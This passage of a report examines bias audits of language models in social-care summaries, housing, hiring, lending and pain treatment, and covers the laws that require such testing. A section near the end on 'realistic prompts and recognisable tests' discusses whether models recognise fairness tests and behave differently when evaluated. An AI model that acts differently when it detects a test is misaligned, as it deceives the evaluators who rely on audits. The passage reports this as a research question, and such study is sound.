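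The gaps can change sharply with a small change to the prompt. When Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou added a statement that a client's best placement before 2019 was the most important fact, the largest gap for the fine-tuned model with summaries rose from 9.7 points to 47.0, while accuracy stayed at 68.6%. Without summaries, the same addition reduced the largest gap.

The published error figures imply that the fine-tuned models' wrong predictions were also further off, typically by more than two levels, compared with about 1.3 for the zero-shot 70B model. An error of two levels could mean predicting a shelter for someone who stayed on the streets.

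The researchers present the result as an advantage of language models over conventional ones, but they did not give the random forest the summaries. Conventional models can also use such summaries, as Demirel and colleagues showed with hospital records.

The nonprofit was not using these predictions to allocate help. If it did, the harm from an error would depend on which clients it put first. A woman whom the model wrongly expected to find housing would lose out if staff gave priority to clients who seemed likely to remain on the streets. If staff concentrated on clients with good prospects instead, she would lose out when the model wrongly expected her to remain homeless.

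### Swapped notes and past placements

Rickman's swapped notes show that gender caused the differences in Gemma's summaries, but not whether the missing details would have affected anyone's care.

The housing audit had data on outcomes, but a past placement, like an arrest or a hospital admission, partly reflects how others treated the person. A placement depends on which landlords accepted the client and where beds were available, and Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou point to a long history of racial discrimination in housing. The strongest predictor was an earlier placement. Stressing it in the zero-shot prompt for the 17B model raised accuracy from 33.1% to 61.5% but also widened the average gap from 2.8 to 4.2 points.

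The housing audit also never changed the gender or race in a casenote. It concluded that the notes added no bias of their own, partly because the reasons the models gave when prompted did not mention race or gender, which is weak evidence. The notes were short and heavily redacted, and longer ones could contain more of a worker's opinions about a client.

### Public bodies that use summarising tools

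More than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), but it is unclear which models. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute that found 85 local authorities using AI transcription tools in social care. These tools record and transcribe conversations, and many also draft a summary. Lincolnshire County Council's social services use no such tools, according to *The use of AI Recording Tools*, the council's undated reply to an information request.

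One widely used product is Magic Notes, from the British company Beam. According to Newcastle City Council's official December 2025 record, *Magic Notes*, an OpenAI model writes the summaries. Staff edit them and copy them into the case system, where they inform care planning and assessments. Rickman's study did not test OpenAI's models or summaries of recorded conversations, so it doesn't show whether Magic Notes treats women and men differently.

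Central government bodies use similar tools. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes one at the Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who is barred from working with children or vulnerable adults in the UK. Its caseworkers handle about 1,200 cases a month and receive an AI summary with each referral that arrives online. The service lists undue reliance on the summaries as a risk in its own record.

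Published equality assessments seem to be rare. The available example is Swindon Borough Council's *Equality Impact Assessment (EqIA)* for Magic Notes, completed in July 2024. It rates the effect on sex as "Neutral" and gives "N/A" as the evidence. It does not compare summaries for women and men, where Rickman's results showed a problem a year later. It mainly covers whether the tool could understand different accents and languages, and the council reports no problems with either in its trial.

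Newcastle's record mentions only a data protection assessment, which the council had not published. In the record, the council acknowledges that summaries could be unfair, particularly to people with strong accents, and responds by citing Beam's figure of 98% transcription accuracy, which doesn't measure what a summary leaves out. According to Guinn's *Bedford council introduces AI tool to transcribe meetings and generate assessments*, about 310 staff use the tool, but the council's committee papers don't show whether it carried out an equality assessment. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) found no adequate assessment of how far those tools discriminate.

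Councils may have assessments that they have not published. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* requires central departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools, but only encourages councils to do so.

Councils' evaluations of AI transcription tools in social work have mostly focused on efficiency and not on the people receiving care, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. The finding comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities, along with senior staff. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that a pilot in Swindon cut the time to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5. The guidance, announced on November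 20, is non-statutory and promotes AI for summarising case notes, among other tasks.

Newcastle and Swindon both rely on staff to check each summary. A social worker who has just had the conversation may well notice a wrong diagnosis or a fall that was left out. But a sentence saying that a woman "requires assistance" is accurate, and the social worker can't tell from it that a man with the same needs might have been described as "unable" to cope. A council would have to compare many summaries, as Rickman did, to find that kind of difference.

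## Audits that find little or no bias, and why audits disagree

Some audits find almost no difference between groups. Two large audits from 2026 tested recent models on decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients. Neither found a gap by race or sex that remained statistically significant after correction for all comparisons, although one found a few gaps when it corrected for each model's comparisons separately. Other audits have found gaps in opposite directions, sometimes in the same model. A null result is stronger evidence when the audit was more likely to detect a real gap.

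### The same application under 40 names

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They started with 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases. They tested each one with 40 names, chosen to suggest a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and changed nothing else. The models rated each one from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked them in groups of four. In the main ranking test, the four differed in quality, and each race appeared equally often at every quality level and list position.

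Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to check a finding from Lukk (2026). *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk's audit of requests for charitable aid, had found that models rated minority applicants slightly higher when scoring them one at a time but ranked some of them lower when comparing applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones, and women against men) in three fields and three question formats. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and Lukk's reversal did not appear.

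The yes-or-no decisions in hiring are the most reassuring result. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval that excludes gaps much above half a point. Under the four-fifths rule, if one group's rate were 56%, the other's would have to fall below about 45% to raise concern. However, the result comes from 12 applications. If most of them were clearly strong or clearly weak, a name could rarely have changed the decision.

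In the ratings, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white names in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending. Either difference would be statistically significant if it were the only one tested, but neither is significant after correction for 36 tests. This correction reduces false positives but can also hide small real effects. A slight advantage for Black names in the ratings is therefore quite possible, though it was too small to show up in the decisions.

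### How small a gap the audit could rule out

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a gap as large as a chosen margin, the smallest gap the researchers care about. A significance test alone does not establish this. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the gaps that Lukk had reported. The table shows the results for Black and white names in hiring.

| Test | Largest gap the data allow | Margin | Ruled out? |
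|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.084 points | 0.090 points | Yes |
| Rankings, 150 groups of four | 0.174 places | 0.067 places | No |
| Rankings, 750 groups of four | 0.052 places | 0.067 places | Yes |

The first 150 groups were too few, so the researchers added 600 after seeing the initial result. They disclosed this and had already fixed the margin, so the addition is a minor weakness. A gap of 0.052 places is equivalent to an applicant dropping one place in about one of every 19 rankings.

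They did not add groups in lending or triage. The smallest ranking gaps they had an 80% chance of detecting were 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, or about 2 and 3.5 times the margin. A ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk reported could therefore exist in either field. The difference in precision comes from sample size, since the hiring rankings were the least precise of the three before they added the extra groups.

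To check that their analysis could find a gap, Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but could not distinguish that from zero. The check therefore worked for gaps several times larger than those in dispute. It tested only the statistics, and the researchers did not measure whether the models associated the names with race. If the models made no such association, the audit would find no racial gap however biased they were.

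### Pain treatment for the same patient

Young and Matthews, who ran EQUITRIAGE, tested pain treatment in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*. They collected 58,080 answers from 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. The cases included 50 written by a clinician and six the researchers drafted with a language model. They presented the patient in each case as a man or woman of one of four races, using either an explicit label or a name, and compared the answers with those for a white man.

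None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing across all of them. Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. On the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. But the ratings depended almost entirely on the clinical case, which left little room for a patient's identity to affect them. An early version of the test left even less room because the prompt included the patient's own pain score, which two of the four models copied every time.

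The audit was much less precise about opioids. The table covers the 238 comparisons on the clinician's cases. For each margin, it gives the number of differences that the researchers could show were within that margin.

| Decision | Within 10 percentage points | Within 5 points | Margin that covers all 238 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer an opioid | 229 | 170 | 16.3 points |
| Recommend the high dose | 222 | 118 | 15.7 points |

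An older study of emergency patients, cited in the paper, found that 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain received an opioid. The audit rules out a gap that large (11 percentage points) in nearly all the comparisons on the clinician's cases. On the six drafted cases, it could not rule out differences of about 20 points for the four models tested first. The absence of large gaps on the clinician's cases is also partly automatic, because nine of the 17 configurations tested on them offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time.

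Correcting for 1,386 comparisons suits a question about language models in general, but a hospital uses one model. When Young and Matthews corrected within each configuration, six differences were significant. In all six, the model gave a Black patient a higher pain rating or more opioids, and the prompt stated the patient's race. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids about 10 percentage points more often to Black men and women than to white men. The analyses were exploratory, so they are weak evidence that the model is biased, but they give a hospital considering it a reason to run a new test.

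The choice of model made a far larger difference. For the same white male patient, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. The clinician chose the low dose in every case. A less compressed copy of Gemma 3 12B, served by a commercial provider, recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than the copy on the researchers' computer. The software and prompt format also differed, so compression may not be the cause. Still, a hospital could not assume that an audit of one copy applied to the other.

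### When a 10% flip rate means nothing

Suppose a model decides whether each of 1,000 patients needs urgent care. It always gives the same answer for 800 of them. The other 200 are borderline, and it answers yes half the time. If an auditor runs identical prompts twice, about 100 of the borderline answers change, so the noise floor is about 10%.

The auditor then describes every patient once as a man and once as a woman, and again finds a flip rate of 10%. That is what would happen if gender had no effect. It is also what would happen if describing a borderline patient as a woman cut the chance of a yes from 50% to 40%:

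| Among the 200 borderline patients | Gender has no effect | Women's chance falls to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Yes as a man, no as a woman | 50 | 60 |
| Yes as a woman, no as a man | 50 | 40 |
| Total flips | 100 | 100 |
| Flip rate among all 1,000 | 10% | 10% |

In the biased case, a net 20 patients lose urgent care when the prompt describes them as women. The flip rate is the same, so the harm is visible only in the direction of the flips. But chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 about 6% of the time, so the auditor would want more cases.

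Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, give the general formula. If $p$ and $q$ are the chances of a yes for the two versions of one case, the expected flip rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\right] + (p-q)^2$$

The first term is the average noise floor of the two versions, and the second is the effect of the changed detail. Because the effect is squared, a 10-point difference in the chance of a yes adds only one point to the flip rate. For a borderline patient in the example, the women's lower noise floor (48% instead of 50%) offsets even that point. The researchers therefore advise auditors to measure the noise floor for both versions and to test the direction of the flips separately.

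They also measured real noise floors, using six models and 16 invented patients. The floors ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, which includes most of EQUITRIAGE's flip rates under its standard prompt. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its floor. Within their main model, the floor was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about whether to urge caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Choosing the least random setting removed the noise in three of four models on the researchers' own computer, but a model on a commercial service still changed 2.3% of its answers. Auditors therefore have to measure the floor on the system they are auditing.

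### Which way the bias runs

In 2023 Tamkin and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on invented decisions about people, such as hiring and credit. According to Lukk, the model favoured women and ethnic minorities. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found bias in the same direction using 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They changed the names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender, and asked eight models to rate the applications. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to white ones.

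Lukk also lists four studies that found penalties for women or minorities, although they too showed the models one person at a time. The models they tested included GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Google's PaLM, all now old.

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the US think tank the Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people. When the choice brought a benefit, such as a mortgage or a promotion, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. This preference was significant in every such scenario except the two medical ones, triage and an organ transplant. When the choice brought a harm, such as eviction or dismissal, the models chose the man 51.3% of the time. Differences by ethnicity were tiny.

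These percentages don't apply to a system that assesses people separately. When a model must choose between two applicants, even a slight preference decides the outcome, whereas a lender can approve both.

### Older and newer models

Audits may disagree about the direction of bias because models have changed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or white. GPT-3.5, from 2023, shortlisted applicants with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women.

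The pain studies support the same conclusion. According to Young and Matthews, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had treated patients differently by race and gender on the clinician's cases that their own study later used.

But the models' age can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, and Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minorities. Claude 2.0 also dates from 2023. The two GPT-3.5 results may come from different versions, but the tasks also differed. In one audit the model gave a yes-or-no answer about a short profile, and in the other it rated a long application.

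### Names, labels and dialect

The way an audit signals race can also change its result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared first names, explicit labels, dialect and earlier chat history. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, asking for medical, salary or legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals of race produced significant gaps in opposite directions. An audit that used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. These figures measure inconsistency better than error, because the majority could itself be wrong and some of the gaps were very small.

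Names usually produced little or no gap, and the models often didn't connect them with race. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to infer a user's race and allowed "unknown" as an answer, it identified Black users from their first names in 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names, and from an explicit label in 99%. Gaebler and colleagues found recognition rates that were usually above 90%, but they had changed full names, pronouns and other details.

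*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) likewise reports that highly explicit signals produce more bias than subtle ones. Weak signals may therefore explain part of the null result in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, which relied on names alone. They can't explain the null result for pain treatment, because stating a patient's race didn't reveal a disadvantage for minority patients either.

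A single name can also create a false finding. In the pain-treatment audit, one copy of Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than a white man's. Most of that gap came from one of the two white male names. The other patients scored 0.13 points higher on average than "Greg Baker", but only 0.01 higher than "Todd Walsh". The researchers didn't test this difference formally, but it is a good reason to use several names for each group.

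Dialect changes the wording of the whole request, so a model can react to unfamiliar text without inferring anyone's race. OLMo 2, one of three models that Tonneau and colleagues tested, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet had the largest dialect gaps. An audit that finds no effect of names therefore doesn't contradict the dialect experiments, or the finding that mortgage denials changed with a neighbourhood's racial make-up.

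### Rating, ranking and choosing

Lukk argues that the form of the question explains much of the disagreement. Across 14 models, Black applicants for charitable aid scored 0.09 points higher than white applicants on a five-point scale, and Asian applicants scored 0.05 points higher. In side-by-side rankings, Asian applicants placed 0.067 places lower than white applicants, while Black applicants ranked no differently. The reversal was statistically clear only for Asian applicants, and both effects were small.

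When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's original requests to their own five models, the two estimates pointed in the same directions but were too imprecise to exclude zero. The reversal may be specific to charitable aid or to those texts. Rozado's results also conflict with a general rule that comparison hurts disadvantaged groups, since the models he tested favoured women when they compared two people.

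The order of the list also affected the results. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect they measured in rankings, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. In Rozado's favourable scenarios, models chose the person listed first 57.2% of the time, a preference about as strong as the one for women. If a lender's software lists applicants alphabetically, the same surnames will benefit every time.

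The cut-off for a favourable decision can also reverse a result. Gaebler and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants before changing any names. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants if a school interviewed only those who scored 5, but worse if it interviewed everyone who scored at least 4. The estimates were imprecise, and the applicants' qualifications may have differed, but two auditors using different cut-offs could have reported opposite conclusions from the same ratings.

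Some disagreements may come from design mistakes. One of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks seemed to show that rewording the prompt lowered Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points compared with white applicants'. They found that their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

### Realistic prompts and recognisable tests

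Short prompts may hide bias that appears in real use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet on simple hiring prompts that told them not to discriminate, and found almost no racial or gender gap. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black or female candidates. The models' explanations of their reasoning sounded neutral, so they did not expose the bias.

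Both audits that found little or no bias used short prompts, which is a serious limitation. A bank's instructions to a model might include its lending policy and a target approval rate, and neither audit tested how a model behaves with those details.

A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. Lukk asked models to divide 10,000 dollars among several requests for aid. When the requests differed only in names that suggested race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When each applicant also had a different story, it split the money equally in only 2% of cases, and the average gap between white and other applicants rose from 36 to 121 dollars. That increase is weaker evidence of hidden bias than it looks, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction. Random variation therefore counts as a gap, and there is more of it when the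 stories differ.

Vohra and Ravikiran offer a simpler explanation for the equal treatment. Their models ranked applications as tied in every group that differed only in names suggesting race, but also in every group that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The prompt allowed ties, and a tie is the sensible answer when applications have no relevant differences.

How often the models said they were being tested for fairness depended on how the researchers asked. When "a test of fairness" was one of the options, models chose it for 70% of the rankings that hid a racial comparison, but also for 74% of those that contained no such comparison. When the models had to describe the purpose in their own words, they called it a fairness test for 2% and 5% of these rankings, respectively. No model described an application shown on its own as a fairness test, so recognition probably does not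 explain the small gaps in ratings and yes-or-no decisions. Recognition could still affect an audit that puts identical applications side by side, but such an audit would produce ties even if the models did not recognise the test, and real applicants are never identical.

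## What the law requires lenders, hospitals and public bodies to test

Very few laws require the tests described so far. Most discrimination law forbids certain conduct and leaves organisations to decide how to check for it. Lenders test their models largely to avoid losing lawsuits, so a change in what people can sue over, such as the 2026 change in US lending law, can also change how much testing lenders do.

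### The new federal rule on lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first covered only sex and marital status. Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds in 1976. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, used the term "effects test" for disparate impact.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from Regulation B in a final rule published on April 22, 2026. The new official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows challenges to neutral criteria only if they are proxies designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to its proposal, and adopted the proposal unchanged. The rule's effective date was July 21, 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's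 *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

Intent is hard to find in a language model. Llama-3.1-8B denied more mortgages when the property was in a mostly Hispanic neighbourhood, but a lender using it might not have wanted or noticed that result. A prompt that states the percentage of minority residents could be evidence of intent, but an ordinary address probably would not be. The personal-loan prices that Coots and colleagues studied would also be harder to challenge under the new rule, because the gaps seem to come from poor calibration.

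Mortgage lenders remain more exposed to disparate-impact claims than other lenders, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows such claims. The CFPB's change therefore matters most for credit that the Act generally doesn't cover, such as personal loans, credit cards and car loans.

### The argument over disparate impact

The CFPB's argument starts with the wording of the credit act. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. In later cases, the Court looked for statutory words about an action's effects as well as its motive. The employment law covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the housing law covers actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit act only forbids discrimination "on the basis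 of" race, sex and the other grounds. The CFPB concludes that this phrase does not refer to effects, and that congressional committee reports, the only basis regulators had given for the effects test, can't replace the missing words.

The CFPB also argues that fear of liability leads lenders to consider race when they set policies, so that their results look balanced. It says this would undermine the act's purpose and raise constitutional concerns about equal protection. It adds that such liability could burden AI developers and users and make it harder to use AI to expand access to credit. Many commenters had warned that intentional discrimination is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that applicants can still challenge proxies and pretexts for discrimination, and that the loss of other claims is "a choice of Congress".

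The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two companies that check lenders for discrimination sued the CFPB in Washington on May 27, 2026. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs* to describe barriers that discriminate in practice. A 1976 Senate report cited *Griggs* as a guide to the credit act, and bills to restrict the act to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. The plaintiffs also argue that a model can "bake in" past discrimination through the data it uses, without anyone intending it.

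Some opponents of the rule answer the concern about racial balancing by arguing that a disparity alone does not make a lender liable. The practice must also lack a legitimate rationale or have a less discriminatory alternative. Other opponents told the CFPB that credit is not limited to a fixed number of applicants, so approving one need not mean refusing another.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) quotes the National Consumer Law Center, one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, as saying that credit discrimination has not ended and can take "new and disguised" forms now that financial products use AI.

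The most difficult precedent for the CFPB is the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans. Like the credit act, that section forbids discrimination without mentioning effects, but the Court held that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB replies that a neighbouring clause protects appraisers who consider neutral factors, a protection that would be unnecessary if the law covered only intentional discrimination. But it concedes in a footnote that Congress added that clause well after the original section, so the clause is weaker evidence of what Congress originally meant.

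Plaintiffs also have no Supreme Court ruling to rely on, because the Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts assumed that it does without deciding the point, and two accepted such claims with little discussion and no analysis of the act's text.

The suits might not settle what the act means. The National Fair Housing Alliance also objects that the public had only 32 days to comment, over the Thanksgiving holiday, and that the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, lacks lawful authority to issue rules. A court could strike down the rule on either ground without interpreting the act. Meanwhile, applicants can still ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading, but the act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later overturns the rule.

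### What lenders still have to do

Even before the change, Regulation B did not require lenders to compare approval rates by race or sex, but the effects test gave them a strong reason to. Two of the plaintiffs, the consultancies BLDS and SolasAI, say they have lost work because lenders now want less of this analysis. They have a financial interest in the case, though one would expect demand to drop. A commenter on the proposal predicted little change in how banks organise their compliance programmes, since states and private parties can still bring disparate-impact claims.

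Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep estimating the demographic make-up of their applicants to check for discrimination. The CFPB declined to add this to the regulation, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed and that it has no authority over other anti-discrimination laws. The rule therefore does not forbid the practice or explicitly allow it.

Outside auditors will also have less data on small-business loans. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a separate rule issued on May 1, 2026 removed prices, reasons for denial, and detailed categories of race and ethnicity from the information that lenders must report. Agarwal and colleagues could compare language models' reasons with lenders' reasons only because mortgage lenders report theirs. Nobody will be able to use the federal data to repeat that comparison for small-business loans.

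The April rule left in place lenders' duty to explain denials. A lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses her, it must either give the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, and it is not enough to say that she didn't reach the qualifying score.

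A language model that decides first and then writes a plausible explanation may not meet that standard. Giving "other" as the reason would not tell the applicant anything specific either. But the duty applies to each applicant individually, so it does not require the lender to check whether its model gives vaguer reasons to people from minority neighbourhoods.

### State action

New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association has asked a federal court to strike the rule down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices. This argument closely resembles the CFPB's, so the dispute over federal law now extends to what states may require.

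In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general used existing state law to reach a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, after alleging that it had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the attorney general said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and keep written policies on their use. It binds only Earnest, and no court ruled on the allegations, but it shows other lenders that a state may treat a failure to test as part of the violation.

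A lender that uses a language model could have the same problem even if it doesn't use a default rate. If the prompt names the applicant's college, the model's output may reflect training text about that college and its students.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required organisations that used high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to complete an impact assessment every year, whether or not anyone had complained. It covered important decisions about lending, health care, housing, insurance and essential government services, among other areas. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before those duties took effect, and reconsidered it in 2026, so the 2024 text may not reflect what organisations must do now.

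### Hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under that section applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include any automated tool that supports clinical decisions. This definition would cover a language model that suggests triage levels.

Since May 1, 2025, a federal rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi set aside the rule's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity, but left the duties on decision tools in place.

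The rule does not require an audit. It sets no fairness measure, no maximum acceptable gap and no obligation to publish results. Whether a hospital's efforts are reasonable can depend on its resources and on what the developer has told it. A hospital using a model like DeepSeek-V3.1 could warn its nurses about bias and argue that it had complied, without checking whether the model gives women with chest pain lower priority than men.

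The duty to identify tools also depends on their inputs. It might not cover a conventional model that uses a patient's neighbourhood but not race, sex or age, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. A language model that processes clinical notes is harder to exclude, because almost every note states the patient's age and sex.

### Police, courts and prisons

No general US law requires police forces, prosecutors or courts to test a language model for bias. Existing binding duties are narrow, and legislators wrote them for conventional risk scores.

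The First Step Act of 2018 requires the attorney general to review the risk assessment system for federal prisoners every year and publish the results. The review must compare how often prisoners with the same risk classification reoffend, including across demographic groups. Northpointe used a similar measure to defend COMPAS. A system could pass this comparison while wrongly classifying far more people from one group as high risk, which was ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS.

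A 2019 California law requires agencies that use pretrial risk assessment tools to validate them at least every three years, measuring their accuracy and any disparate effect by gender, race or ethnicity. The law would not cover a language model that drafts a police report or summarises a case file.

An April 2025 White House memorandum requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it. The memorandum does not bind state courts or local police, which handle most criminal cases.

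Courts have been reluctant to require testing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant argued that a judge's use of his COMPAS risk score at sentencing violated his right to due process, partly because the calculation was secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the score if the report on the defendant included written warnings. One warning says that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether this is so.

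British public bodies face a stronger duty under the Equality Act 2010, which requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police had breached this duty because they never tried to establish whether the facial recognition software they used was biased by race or sex. The supplier's refusal to reveal its training data did not excuse them. The case did not concern summarising tools, but on the same reasoning, a council that relies on a supplier's overall accuracy figure for such a tool may not have done enough to meet the duty.

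### The European Union

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. It lists high-risk uses in its Annex III and sets duties for the companies that build and use systems for them. Many of the decisions examined in earlier sections are on the list:

| Area | High-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Finance | Assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud; assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance |
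| Health and public services | Emergency patient triage; prioritising emergency calls; deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, including health care |
| Criminal justice | Assessing the risk that someone will offend or reoffend; judging the reliability of evidence; helping judges to interpret facts and apply the law |

The act also bans some practices outright, including predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits.

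Developers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose. That removes an obstacle Coots and colleagues faced in the United States, where they had to estimate borrowers' race.

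Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most of these systems. The same duty applies to banks that score borrowers and to companies that price life or health insurance. But the act doesn't specify a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups, so a developer could report calibration and leave out the false positive rate.

Summaries of care records may fall outside these duties. The act exempts a system that only performs a preparatory task, unless it profiles people. A supplier could argue that a summary only helps prepare for a social worker's decision. An opponent could answer that summarising someone's health and ability to cope is profiling. Whether the exemption applies matters because Rickman found that Gemma's summaries described women's needs less fully than men's, even though they made no recommendations.

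None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The Annex III duties now start on December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028.

### New York City's compulsory bias audit

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023, under Local Law 144. An independent auditor must have examined the software within the previous year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The law covers only hiring and promotion, but it offers rare evidence of what happens when a government requires audits.

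The auditor calculates the share of applicants that the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each share by the highest one to get an impact ratio, as in the four-fifths rule. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

That choice can hide a large gap among the top candidates. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the employer interviews the 40 with the highest scores:

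| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 110 (55%) | 90 (45%) | 0.82 |
| Score in the top 40 | 28 (14%) | 12 (6%) | 0.43 |

The employer would publish the ratio of 0.82, although women were less than half as likely as men to get an interview.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices to applicants from only 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the city's rules apply only if the tool's output replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor. If an employer decides that its managers will give the score less weight than that, it doesn't have to publish anything.

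In December 2025 the New York State comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement and found it ineffective. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants seldom know how a tool scored them or anyone else, so they are poorly placed to complain. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff misdirected 75% of them.

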